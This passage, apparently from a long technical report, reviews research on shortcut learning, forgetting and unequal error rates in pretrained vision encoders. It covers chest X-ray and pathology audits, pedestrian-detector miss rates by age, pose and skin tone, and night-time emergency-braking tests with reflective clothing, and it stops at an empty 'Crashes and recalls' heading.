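LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. Mao and colleagues describe it as better than full fine-tuning at preserving knowledge, but its advantage in this comparison is only 0.3 points, and it did worse on traffic questions than no fine-tuning. Their own method, the Drive Expert Adapter, also keeps the base model fixed and selects learned prompts and small specialised modules to suit the scene. It retained the most but still lost about a fifth of the original recall.

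The scores measure what a model mentions, which may differ from what its encoder represents. Fine-tuning on short answers about traffic could teach a model to leave out a goose that it still represents well. The loss might also be in the part of the model that produces language. *SpurLens* (2025) examines misleading cues in a related model, Qwen2-VL. It reports that linear classifiers on the vision encoder alone had accuracy gaps similar to the full model's, which suggests that the encoder was at least partly responsible. Mao and colleagues did not run a comparable test for forgetting. Their base models had also learned from captions, so the percentages do not apply to an encoder such as DINOv3.

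Fine-tuning can cause forgetting even when it leaves an unused weight alone, as it did in the linear example. A small change to that example shows how. Suppose the second feature is now a useful one that detects wheelchairs, and a seated person matches the usual standing outline only weakly, so that x = (−0.5, 1). With the pretrained weights (1, 1), the score is 0.5 and the classifier detects the person. Fine-tuning on people on foot raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the wheelchair weight at 1. The score falls to −0.5, and the classifier misses the wheelchair user.

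*DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026), a study of manipulated photographs, found signs of a similar problem in DINOv3. Full fine-tuning on 5,123 images failed for the small and base versions of the encoder, which reached average F1 scores of only 0.221 and 0.110 out of 1. F1 penalizes both missed and falsely marked regions. The paper suggests that with so few labels, full fine-tuning may overwrite what the encoder had learned, while LoRA preserves it. But training was unstable, and that alone could produce such low scores.

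## Inspecting pretrained models for shortcuts and unequal errors

A team that downloads an encoder usually cannot repeat its pretraining on different data, but it can trace which parts of an image produce the encoder's features, or compare error rates across patient groups, hospitals or other data sources.

Researchers who trace features often look for the Clever Hans effect, in which a model reaches the right answer through the wrong cue. The effect is named after a horse that supposedly did sums and tapped out the results with a hoof. According to heise online's *Smart Hans effect*, the answers were correct, but the horse could tell from its trainer when to stop tapping. A test with the trainer present could not reveal this. Similarly, a network that relies on one hospital's stamp can score well on test images from that hospital.

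In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in published encoders and factory defect detectors. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of them work. "Unsupervised" in the title is broader than "self-supervised", since it also covers CLIP, which learned from captions, and software that detects unusual images.

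### How BiLRP explains a similarity score

Many heat maps show which pixels raised one particular output, such as a score for "pedestrian". A pretrained encoder has only features and no such output yet. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore ask why an encoder gives two images similar features. They measure the similarity of images x and x′ as

y = Σₖ Φₖ(x) Φₖ(x′),

where Φₖ(x) is the k-th feature of image x. To explain a single feature, they use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method works backwards through the network and divides each neuron's score among the neurons below it, in proportion to what each contributed. BiLRP extends it to pairs of images:

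BiLRP(y) = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′)).

The symbol ⊗ means that the software multiplies the contribution of each part of the first image by the contribution of each part of the second. This gives one number for each pair of parts, and together the numbers account for the similarity.

Suppose two X-rays each show a pair of lungs and a printed letter, and the encoder has two features. In both images, the lungs contribute 1 to the first feature and the letter contributes 3 to the second. The similarity is 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, and the pair of letters accounts for 9 of the 10. Real images have too many pixels to list every pair readably, so the researchers group pixels into patches, drop the pairs with values near zero and draw the rest as lines between the two images.

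The method needs no labels and no prior guess about the cue, but a person still has to look at the lines and decide whether the parts they connect are a legitimate reason to call the images similar.

### Printed text in chest X-rays

Kauffmann and colleagues first examined PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on captioned radiology images. To simulate the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when images of the disease were scarce, they combined two collections of chest X-rays. One came from a single hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and predated the pandemic, so all its images were negative. The other, hosted on GitHub, drew on many sources and had 342 positive and 193 negative images. The team froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on its features.

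The table gives the results on the test images. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative images.

| Test images | Positive | Negative | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 70 | 70 | 88.6% (balanced) | 14% |
| GitHub | 70 | 25 | 75.2% (balanced) | 40% |
| NIH | 0 | 45 | 100% | 0% |

The classifier had a serious fault that was not visible in the overall score. It wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative GitHub images, or 40%. With so few images, a 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 23% to 59%, but even 23% would be poor for a diagnostic tool.

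BiLRP showed that the similarity between positive images came from printed annotations they shared. Heat maps showed that the classifier used annotations in the upper right corner of negative images as evidence against the disease. The annotations on the negative GitHub images differed from those on the NIH images, which helps explain why the classifier so often classified these GitHub images as positive.

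The labelled data was at least partly responsible. All 272 positive training images came from GitHub, and 94% of the 2,720 negative ones came from NIH, so a classifier could do well in training by identifying the source. PubMedCLIP's features made that easy, but the link between source and disease came from how the researchers combined the collections. They did not repeat the test with another encoder, so the experiment cannot show how many of the ten errors different pretraining would have prevented.

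### Trucks with logos and fish with people

Kauffmann and colleagues next compared CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and a supervised network on the same images, all with the ResNet-50 architecture. Like SimCLR, Barlow Twins matches two altered views of an image, but it prevents collapse in a different way. They trained linear classifiers on each encoder's features to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish in ImageNet.

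BiLRP indicated that CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a text logo in the lower left corner. To test this, the researchers inserted a similar logo into all 400 truck test pictures. For fish pictures, BiLRP indicated that CLIP relied on people's faces, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on their bodies. The researchers therefore used an object detector to find the fish pictures that contained people, and reweighted the classes so that the presence of a person no longer helped predict the species.

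| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, with people | Fish, without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The truck result is convincing because the logo was the only change. Adding it lowered the accuracy of CLIP's classifier by 4.5 points, or 18 pictures, while classifiers using the other encoders lost less than one point. With the logo present, 55.1% of CLIP's errors were other vehicles labeled as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders.

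The fish accuracies are harder to interpret because SimCLR scored about 78.5% both on pictures with people and on pictures without them, but 82.2% on the full set. If the two groups simply split the full set between them, they could not both score below its average, so reweighting must explain some of the drop. Only Barlow Twins did clearly worse on pictures with people than on pictures without them.

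The errors give better evidence of a shortcut. In the fish pictures with people, more than 70% of the mistakes made with SimCLR and Barlow Twins were fish misclassified as one of the six species most often pictured with people. The figure for the supervised network was 55.4%, but that network had an advantage because it was pretrained on ImageNet's labels, which include these fish classes.

Features that respond strongly to people may be what a pedestrian detector needs, but they would be a weakness if they captured less about what a person is holding or pushing, such as a wheelchair or a pram, as a result. Kauffmann and colleagues did not test this on road scenes.

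### How cropping can favour central figures

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these effects arise less from the data than from how the encoders learn. SimCLR and Barlow Twins both learn by matching random crops of the same photograph. In pictures of anglers holding fish, the person is often in the middle and appears in both crops, so the encoder can match the crops using the person's body alone.

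A simplified calculation shows how strongly cropping can favour the centre of a photograph. Suppose every crop is half as wide and half as tall as the photograph and is placed at random. The centre then lies in every crop, while a point one tenth of the way in from the left and top edges lies in only 4% of crops, and in both crops of about one pair in 625. Real crops vary in size, which weakens the effect, but a pedestrian at the side of a driving frame would still be a less reliable cue for matching than the vehicle straight ahead.

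Learning one useful cue can also prevent an encoder from learning another, which is called feature suppression. SimCLR's gradient, given earlier, weights each comparison image by its share pₖ of the loss denominator. If the angler's jacket makes the two crops far more similar to each other than to anything else in the batch, all those shares are close to zero. The gradient is then small, so training does little to make the encoder learn about the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues cite earlier analyses of such biases, including *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* by Robinson and colleagues (2021) and *Addressing feature suppression in unsupervised visual representations* by Li and colleagues (2023).

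Two controlled experiments described earlier fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues changed the strength of SimCLR's colour distortion, and Assran and colleagues changed the cluster sizes that the loss favoured. In both experiments, changing the training method altered what the encoder learned from the same kind of images.

The evidence for the cropping explanation is weaker. Kauffmann and colleagues inferred it by comparing published encoders, and did not retrain one with different crops. CLIP also learned from different pictures than a network trained on ImageNet, so the data, the captions or both could explain why it relies on logos and SimCLR does not. Kauffmann and colleagues plausibly attribute CLIP's behaviour to the fact that text and faces often help to match a picture with its caption.

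If this explanation is right, adding more photographs of anglers would not make an encoder represent fish better, because it could still match the crops using the person alone. Photographs of fish without people might help by removing that cue. What the encoder learns would then depend on which cue the training method makes easiest to learn and how often the data include a cue that is easier to learn than the fish.

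### A defect detector that relied on noise

The study's industrial test used D2Neighbors, a much simpler system that detects anomalies without a pretrained encoder. It stores images of faultless products and scores a new image by its pixel-by-pixel distance from the most similar stored ones. If the score is above a threshold, it reports a defect. On a public set of product photographs, it did well in five of 15 categories (bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood), with an average F1 score of 0.92.

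Heat maps showed that part of the score came from fine, irrelevant detail in the background. To test whether this mattered, Kauffmann and colleagues changed how the software shrank the photographs. The original method kept one pixel and ignored its neighbours, which leaves jagged edges and speckle. The new method smoothed neighbouring pixels together. Although this made the images cleaner, the average F1 score fell to 0.80 and the share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%.

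Cleaner images can hide a defect. Suppose speckle adds 60 to every product's score, a scratch adds 50, and the threshold is 100. A scratched product scores 110, so the software reports it. The new resizing method removes the speckle from new images but not from the stored ones, which halves the speckle's contribution to 30. The scratched product now scores 80 and passes inspection.

PatchCore, a more advanced detector that does use features from a pretrained network, also lost accuracy. Its average F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.85, and its score for toothbrushes fell from 0.89 to 0.64. A routine software update in a factory could cause such a change, and testing on images from before the update would not reveal it.

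### Removing the cue

Kauffmann and colleagues repaired the defect detectors by blurring every image, both in training and in use. On images resized with the new method, blurring raised the F1 score of D2Neighbors from 0.80 to 0.93 and that of PatchCore from 0.85 to 0.96.

In an early layer of CLIP, they removed the feature maps that responded most strongly to text, leaving the rest of the encoder unchanged. A feature map records where in an image one learned pattern appears.

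| Feature maps removed | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing five maps almost eliminated the effect of the logo without lowering accuracy on the original pictures. Removing 20 evidently took away useful information too. The researchers reported no such repair for the X-ray or fish tests. Text is useful in other tasks, so a driving system with the same repair might read road signs less well. A developer who alters an encoder that has many uses therefore needs to test it again in each of them.

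These repairs depend on someone recognising the cue, which is easy for a logo but difficult for a pattern people cannot see. CLP, a magazine for clinical laboratories, reports that researchers at Harvard Medical School found that pathology models inferred patients' demographics from tissue samples. Senior author Kun-Hsing Yu called reading demographics from a slide a "mission impossible" for a human pathologist. A heat map of such a slide would highlight tissue and might not look suspicious.

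A heat map also cannot measure how often a shortcut causes harm. It can show that a classifier attends to printed text, but it could look much the same whether the text causes errors in 1% of patients or 40%. The text may even have little effect on the output, as Muhumuza and Kalenzi's results suggested when they switched off attention to it. To measure harm, researchers need labelled test cases and separate error rates for each group, which is how they audit medical models and pedestrian detectors.

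### Sex, race and age gaps in chest X-ray models

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, used 127,118 chest X-rays from 42,884 patients to audit a proprietary encoder. They used 38,240 of the images for testing and resampled them to balance race, age and disease frequency. They could access only the encoder's features, through a programming interface, so they had to keep the encoder frozen and train classifiers on those features. They compared the encoder with an ordinary network that they had pretrained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned on X-rays from the same dataset.

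The researchers first looked for demographic differences in the two models' features. They compared women with men, and each pair of three racial groups (Asian, Black and White), along each of the three main directions of variation, which mostly captured disease. The proprietary encoder showed significant differences in 10 of these 12 comparisons, and the ordinary network in four. These differences don't necessarily cause errors, because a classifier may ignore them.

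They then measured performance as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, with the threshold set so that the overall false positive rate was 20%. For recognising X-rays with no abnormality, classifiers on the proprietary encoder scored 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than their average over all groups. For detecting fluid around the lungs, they scored 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. These are relative reductions, so an 11.6% reduction from an average of 0.50 would give a score of about 0.44. The gaps were larger than with the ordinary network, which also performed better overall.

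The audit found unequal performance, but it does not show that self-supervised pretraining caused it. The encoder's developers had pretrained it with disease labels taken from radiology reports. The encoder was also frozen, while the ordinary network could adapt all its layers to the dataset used for testing. More than 700,000 of the roughly 800,000 X-rays in the encoder's pretraining set came from India, which Glocker and colleagues suggest may have contributed to the racial gaps. They had too little information about the data to check. They expect similar biases in fully self-supervised encoders, which tend to group patients who look alike, but they had no such model to test.

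The gaps can be much larger for rarer findings. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model that learned from X-rays and text, using 39,053 images from the PadChest dataset. The underdiagnosis rate differed between women and men by more than five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. It differed between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 by more than 20 points for 45 of the 48.

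The most extreme gaps may be unreliable because they come from findings with few images. The largest gap between the sexes was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, which appeared in only 102 images. For tracheostomy tubes, with 163 images, the age gap was 100 points, meaning that the model missed every case in one age group and none in the other. This is much more likely to happen when one of the groups is tiny. The model also learned from text, so these results are weak evidence about encoders trained on images alone.

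### Pathology encoders that identify the hospital

Evidence about self-supervised encoders is more direct in pathology, where developers often pretrain them on small patches of digitised tissue slides. Laboratories use different stains and scanners, so each laboratory's slides have a recognisable appearance. A classifier can use this appearance as a shortcut to the diagnosis, just as it can use the text that scanners stamp on X-rays.

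de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public encoders on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar features. They divided the total number of these neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. A ratio below 1 means that the centre has more influence on which patches lie close together. They also trained linear classifiers to predict the cancer type and the centre. The table gives four of the encoders.

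| Encoder | Robustness ratio | Accuracy, cancer type | Accuracy, medical centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0% | 99.3% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 82.9% | 98.7% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3% | 95.6% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75.4% | 96.0% |

Only Virchow2 had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. A newer version was not always more robust, as the two Phikon encoders show.

Features that reveal the hospital do harm only if a classifier uses them, so de Jong and colleagues also examined the errors. Their classifier gave each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, so they could identify the neighbours behind each mistake. If the hospital had no influence, 20% of these misleading neighbours would have come from the same hospital as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. These neighbours showed a different cancer from the patch, so the result can't be explained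 by several patches coming from the same patient's tumour. This is strong evidence that the look of each hospital's images contributed to this simple classifier's errors, though a clinical product may use a classifier that is less sensitive to it.

The ratio has a weakness, because a neighbour with the same cancer type and the same centre counts in both totals and pulls the result towards 1. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, introduced a larger benchmark, PathoROB, with a revised index. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) gives the formula as

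RI = Σ SO / (Σ SO + Σ OS),

where SO counts neighbours with the same biological class from another centre, and OS counts those with another class from the same centre. The calculation leaves out neighbours from the same physical unit, such as the same slide or patient. Suppose a patch has 50 neighbours, of which 20 match only its cancer type, 10 match only its centre, 15 match both and 5 match neither. The earlier ratio is 35/25 = 1.4, while the new index is 20/30 = 0.67. The two scales are therefore not comparable, and the new one cannot exceed 1.

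*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) states that PathoROB covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 encoders Kömen and colleagues tested scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Encoders pretrained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.69). This suggests that pretraining data matters, but larger datasets often go with larger networks and more hospitals, and comparing finished models cannot separate these factors. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* adds that models combining images with text reports were among the best. Pretraining with captions or reports may therefore reduce a shortcut in one setting, even though it seems to have led CLIP to rely on logos.

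Differences in appearance between hospitals' slides are hard to correct for after pretraining. Kömen and colleagues adjusted the colours of the slides and corrected the features for differences between centres, but the two steps together did not eliminate the loss of accuracy. Further training of the encoder has worked better. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), it raised the index of every encoder tested by 0.048 to 0.366 and brought scores towards about 0.9. However, on one of the three datasets, neighbouring patches shared a biological class slightly less often after this training.

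### Gaps that self-supervised encoders narrowed

Self-supervised pretraining can also reduce inequality. In 2024, Vaidya and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* of pathology models trained on public datasets in which most patients were white. They tested the models on slides from more than 4,300 patients. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models*, the hospital group's account of the work, gives these gaps in correct classifications between white and Black patients:

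- 3.7% for identifying the subtype of a breast cancer
- 10.9% for identifying the subtype of a lung cancer
- 16% for predicting a mutation called IDH1 in brain tumours

Giving more weight to patients from under-represented groups during training barely helped. Replacing the image encoder with a large self-supervised one narrowed the gaps between groups but did not close them. The hospital group attributes the improvement to richer features. However, these encoders had also learned from large datasets, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of training without labels from the effects of dataset size and network size. Some demographic groups were also small, which makes their error rates uncertain.

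*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found a similar advantage across different laboratories. It compared seven models on 14 types of soft tissue tumour, and the foundation models consistently outperformed older networks on slides from outside the original institution. Even the best foundation models lost 6–10% of their accuracy on slides stained at several other institutions. Adding a small number of those slides to the classifier's training data removed much of this loss. For these tumours, at least, the features evidently contained much of the information needed to classify slides from other laboratories, but the classifier had lacked examples of them.

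## Audits, track tests and failures of road perception

Researchers can audit pedestrian detectors much as they audit chest X-ray models, by labelling the people in street images by group and comparing miss rates. Motoring clubs and research institutes test whole cars on closed tracks, where engineers drive towards a dummy and record whether the car brakes. Crash investigations and recalls document failures on public roads. All of this evidence concerns finished systems, in which pretraining is one of several possible causes of an error.

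### Miss rates by age, gender and skin tone

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern started much of the debate in 2019 with *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, which reported that detectors did worse on pedestrians with darker skin. The evidence was narrow because it came from one dataset and two general-purpose detectors, as *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out.

Li and colleagues ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images from four sets of street photographs, three European and one American. Annotators labelled 20,115 pedestrians as adults or children and 16,070 as male or female. The American set already had skin-tone labels for 3,513 people. The team left out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or substantially hidden, because annotators cannot label such people reliably. They counted a pedestrian as detected if the overlap between the detector's box and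 the true box was more than half of the total area covered by the two boxes.

The table gives miss rates averaged over the eight detectors.

| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

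The detectors missed children nearly twice as often as adults, and the gap was statistically significant for all eight detectors. Men and women had almost equal miss rates by day. At night, the average miss rate was 3.4 percentage points higher for women than for men, and the gap was significant for six detectors.

The results for skin tone do not support the 2019 finding. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points, and the four detectors designed for pedestrians showed no significant gap. The audit's first preprint, from August 2023, reported a disadvantage of 7.5 points for people with darker skin. The average difference in the revised version is 0.4 points in the other direction, so the earlier figure should no longer count as evidence.

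How unfair a detector appears also depends on the measure of fairness. Faster R-CNN missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children, a gap of 20.8 points, while PRNet missed 44.7% and 61.3%, a gap of 16.6. PRNet has the smaller gap but is far more dangerous for both groups.

### Light, size and small samples

The gap in miss rate between children and adults is 22.5 percentage points by day and 25.5 at night, but only 20.1 over all the images. The overall gap is smaller because detectors miss more people of both groups at night, and a smaller share of the children were in night images. The published miss rates imply that this share was about 12% for children and about 26% for adults. If the children had the same mix of day and night images as the adults, the overall gap would be about 23 points.

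By the same calculation, the night images contain only 71 children. YOLOX missed 39 of them, or 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 43% to 66%. The rain images contain only about 20 children. Li and colleagues observe that three of the four pedestrian detectors no longer had a significant age gap in rain. But the average gap across all eight detectors was 21.6 points in rain and 21.3 in dry weather, so the loss of significance probably reflects the small sample.

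It is harder to separate age from size. In a simple camera model, a person who is H metres tall and Z metres away has a height in the image of

h = fH/Z

pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 2,000, an adult of 1.7 metres at a distance of 30 metres is 113 pixels tall, and a child of 1.1 metres is 73. The child looks as small as an adult 46 metres away.

Li and colleagues found that both children and missed pedestrians tend to have small bounding boxes, and they suggest that this may explain the age gap in detection. They did not compare children and adults of equal height in pixels, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain at equal size. Even if size explains the gap, the child is no safer, because the car needs to stop at the same distance for a child as for an adult. But if small size causes most of the misses, a sharper camera may help more than training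 on more pictures of children.

The rule that excludes people below 50 pixels may also make the gap look smaller than it is. In the example, it removes children beyond 44 metres but keeps adults up to 68 metres away. The children in the test are therefore probably closer to the car, on average, than the adults.

Children made up 2.9% of the people with age labels, so adults outnumbered them about 33 to 1. To check whether this imbalance affected the result, Li and colleagues randomly removed up to 80% of the adults from the test, and each detector's age gap changed by less than three points. A small change is expected, because removing adults at random should leave their average miss rate about the same. The check rules out an effect of the proportions in the test set, but it cannot show whether the detectors missed children because children were rare in the training data. The team did not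 count the children in that data.

### Pose and hidden limbs

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, audited eight detectors on a much larger sample of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. Each person was labelled with 17 joints and a body angle, which software used to work out the pose. For instance, it classed the legs as apart if a knee was bent by more than 12 degrees or the legs opened from the hips by more than 10.

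A detector gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, and researchers choose a cutoff below which they ignore boxes. ALFNet missed 7.2% of pedestrians when Khoshkdahan and colleagues counted every box, 34.1% with a cutoff of 0.25 and 60.6% with a cutoff of 0.75. Miss rates from audits with different cutoffs are therefore not comparable.

With the cutoff at 0.25, the average differences were as follows.

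| Pose with the higher miss rate | Compared with | Shares of the dataset | Difference in miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs together | Legs apart | 38.9% and 61.1% | 6.8 points |
| Elbows straight | An elbow bent | 74.7% and 25.3% | 4.9 points |
| Side-on | Facing the car | 31.3% and 38.6% | 3.0 points |
| Side-on | Back to the car | 31.3% and 30.1% | 6.3 points |

People seen side-on are often crossing the road, so the last two rows matter most for safety. Hidden legs raised the miss rate more than any pose did. The miss rate was 21.1 points higher on average when a hip, knee or ankle was out of sight, compared with 12.2 points for a joint in the arm or shoulder and 4.7 for a point on the head. These detectors seem to rely on seeing the legs, which a parked car can hide.

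Rarer poses were not consistently harder to detect. Only a quarter of the pedestrians had a bent elbow, but the detectors missed a smaller share of them than of the others, perhaps because a bent arm gives a more distinctive outline. People with their backs to the car were the rarest of the three orientations and the easiest to detect. These shares describe the test images, and the detectors were trained on other datasets, which may have had a different mix. Still, the result suggests that counting examples is not enough to predict a detector's weaknesses.

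Khoshkdahan and colleagues also repeated the analysis with only the people more than 110 pixels tall. Every difference kept its direction, and none changed by more than about 1.4 points. They call the effect of size negligible. That is reasonable for the legs, where the difference changed by 0.1 points, but less so for people seen side-on, whose disadvantage against people facing the car grew by 1.2 points, from 3.0. Because this disadvantage was larger among taller people in the images, the small size of distant pedestrians cannot be the cause.

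### Comparing detectors with related training

Some of the detectors in these audits share part of their design or training, which helps narrow down where a gap comes from. In the audit by Li and colleagues, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN have the same type of backbone, but their age gaps were 30.0, 20.8 and 21.4 points. RetinaNet also missed 14.4% of adults, while the other two missed about 5%. The layers that developers add to the backbone, and how they train and adjust the whole detector, evidently make a large difference.

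For a closer comparison, Khoshkdahan and colleagues took YOLOv12-S, a general-purpose detector trained on labelled everyday photographs, and fine-tuned it on CityPersons, a labelled set of street images. The table gives the results at a cutoff of 0.75.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall miss rate | 62.0% | 56.8% |
| Extra misses, legs together | 12.6 points | 6.8 points |
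| Extra misses, elbows straight | 7.7 points | 4.3 points |
| Extra misses, side-on compared with facing | 4.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Extra misses, side-on compared with back | 7.7 points | 11.5 points |

Both versions began with the same weights, so fine-tuning caused the changes. It reduced the gaps for legs and elbows by nearly half but widened both gaps for people seen side-on. This growing disadvantage for people crossing the road isn't visible in the overall miss rate, which fell.

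The version of Cascade R-CNN in this audit had the lowest overall miss rate, 5.6% at a cutoff of 0.25, and the smallest gaps. Its developers had trained it on several large and varied datasets before fine-tuning it on street images. This fits the idea that broad early training helps, but the detector also has a different architecture from the others.

Neither audit tests the effect of self-supervised pretraining, because neither includes a detector whose backbone the researchers identify as self-supervised. No published audit appears to have compared self-supervised and supervised encoders in the same detector across groups of pedestrians. Such an audit would change only the encoder and keep the added layers, labelled images and confidence cutoff the same. The PASS experiment does not provide this comparison, because its detection scores are for people as a whole and are not broken down by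 group.

### Night tests with reflective clothing

A track test covers the whole system, from the camera to the brakes. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 cars for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Each car drove at 40 km/h toward an adult dummy moving across a crosswalk in the dark. The team varied the street lighting and the dummy's clothes, and ran up to three trials for each combination of lighting, clothes and crossing direction.

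The table gives the average speed reduction with low beams, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A reduction of 100% means the car stopped in time. The US government recommends 20 lux of light at crosswalks.

| Car | Street lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Black clothes with reflective strips | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
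| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

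The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its trials, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%. The clearest effect came from the reflective strips on the dummy's limbs and joints, where they help human drivers recognise the movement of a person. At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% for a dummy in black clothes but did not slow at all when the same clothes had strips on them. The lighting was the same in both cases and the strips reflect more light back to the car, so darkness cannot explain the difference.

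Kidd and Spivey say the reason is unclear. They suggest that the systems may have registered the strips as separate pieces instead of one human figure, and conclude that either the hardware is insufficient or the detection software is too brittle. If the software is at fault, the training data may have lacked people in such clothing, or the software may filter out bright reflections, which signs and posts also produce. The strips could also overexpose part of the camera image.

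The Subaru's success shows that a production car can do well in the test. Its system uses two cameras, which can measure an object's distance without first recognising it as a person. That may have made the system less dependent on the dummy's outline, although the test did not measure this.

The standard IIHS night test, which used dummies in black shirts and blue trousers, had not revealed the problem and had given the Honda the second-highest night rating. Kidd and Spivey warn that using identical dummies may encourage manufacturers to design for the dummy, and they recommend more varied clothing. The sample was small and the team did not test for statistical significance, so some results, such as the Honda performing better with white clothes at 10 lux than at 20, may be due to chance.

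AAA, the American motoring federation, tested four cars with a robotic pedestrian at the same speed. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, emergency braking had improved, but results were mixed when the pedestrian wore high-visibility clothing.

### ADAC's case against the classification software

In 2026 the German motoring club ADAC ran night tests with six cars: a Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. According to the club's press release, published in Städtische Allgemeine Zeitung as *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten*, the testers first found the highest speed at which each car could avoid a dummy without reflective clothing in each scenario. They then used that speed as the reference for the tests with reflective clothing.

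All six cars avoided an adult dummy in an ordinary high-visibility vest, but nearly all of them failed to detect it or reacted far too late when it wore the standard reflective workwear of builders, police and rescue crews. All six also recognised a child dummy in dark clothes, but nearly all failed when it had reflective clothes and a school bag. Only the Mercedes recognised a child in reflective clothing who ran out from behind a parked car. But Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht* reports that the Mercedes also had trouble with the workwear, where it warned too late or could not fully prevent a collision.

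ADAC suspects the software that classifies road users more than the sensors. The test gives this some support. Each car had detected a dummy in dark clothes in time at the reference speed, so its sensors could pick up a person under those conditions. The Mercedes also showed that a car can recognise a child in reflective clothing. An ADAC spokesman told dpa-AFX, for *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*, that the club's experts suspect reflective strips close to the ground, such as those on work trousers, of causing the problem, which would explain why the vest caused no trouble.

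The IIHS results partly agree. With little or no street lighting, the Mazda slowed more for the reflective jacket than for plain black clothes, but did not slow at all for strips on the limbs. The Honda did not brake for either the jacket or the strips. Khoshkdahan and colleagues' audit found that hidden legs had a large effect, so strips on the legs could plausibly confuse a detector, but checking this would require the cars' internal outputs, which nobody has published.

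The evidence does not rule out the sensors as the cause. A camera that records dark clothes well may still be dazzled by a reflector, and that problem would arise before the system classifies anything. The child test changed both the clothes and the bag, so it cannot separate their effects. Each car was tested at the highest speed at which it could still avoid a collision, so even a short delay could cause one. These reference speeds differed between cars, so ADAC warns against comparing the cars with one another.

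Even if the classification software is responsible, the cause may not be pretraining. ADAC expects that manufacturers could fix many of the cars with a software update, but an update might change the encoder, the layers that classify its features, a confidence cutoff or the rule for when to brake. The club still advises people to wear reflective clothing, because being visible to human drivers reduces their risk by much more than the braking system's errors add to it.

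### Crashes and recalls

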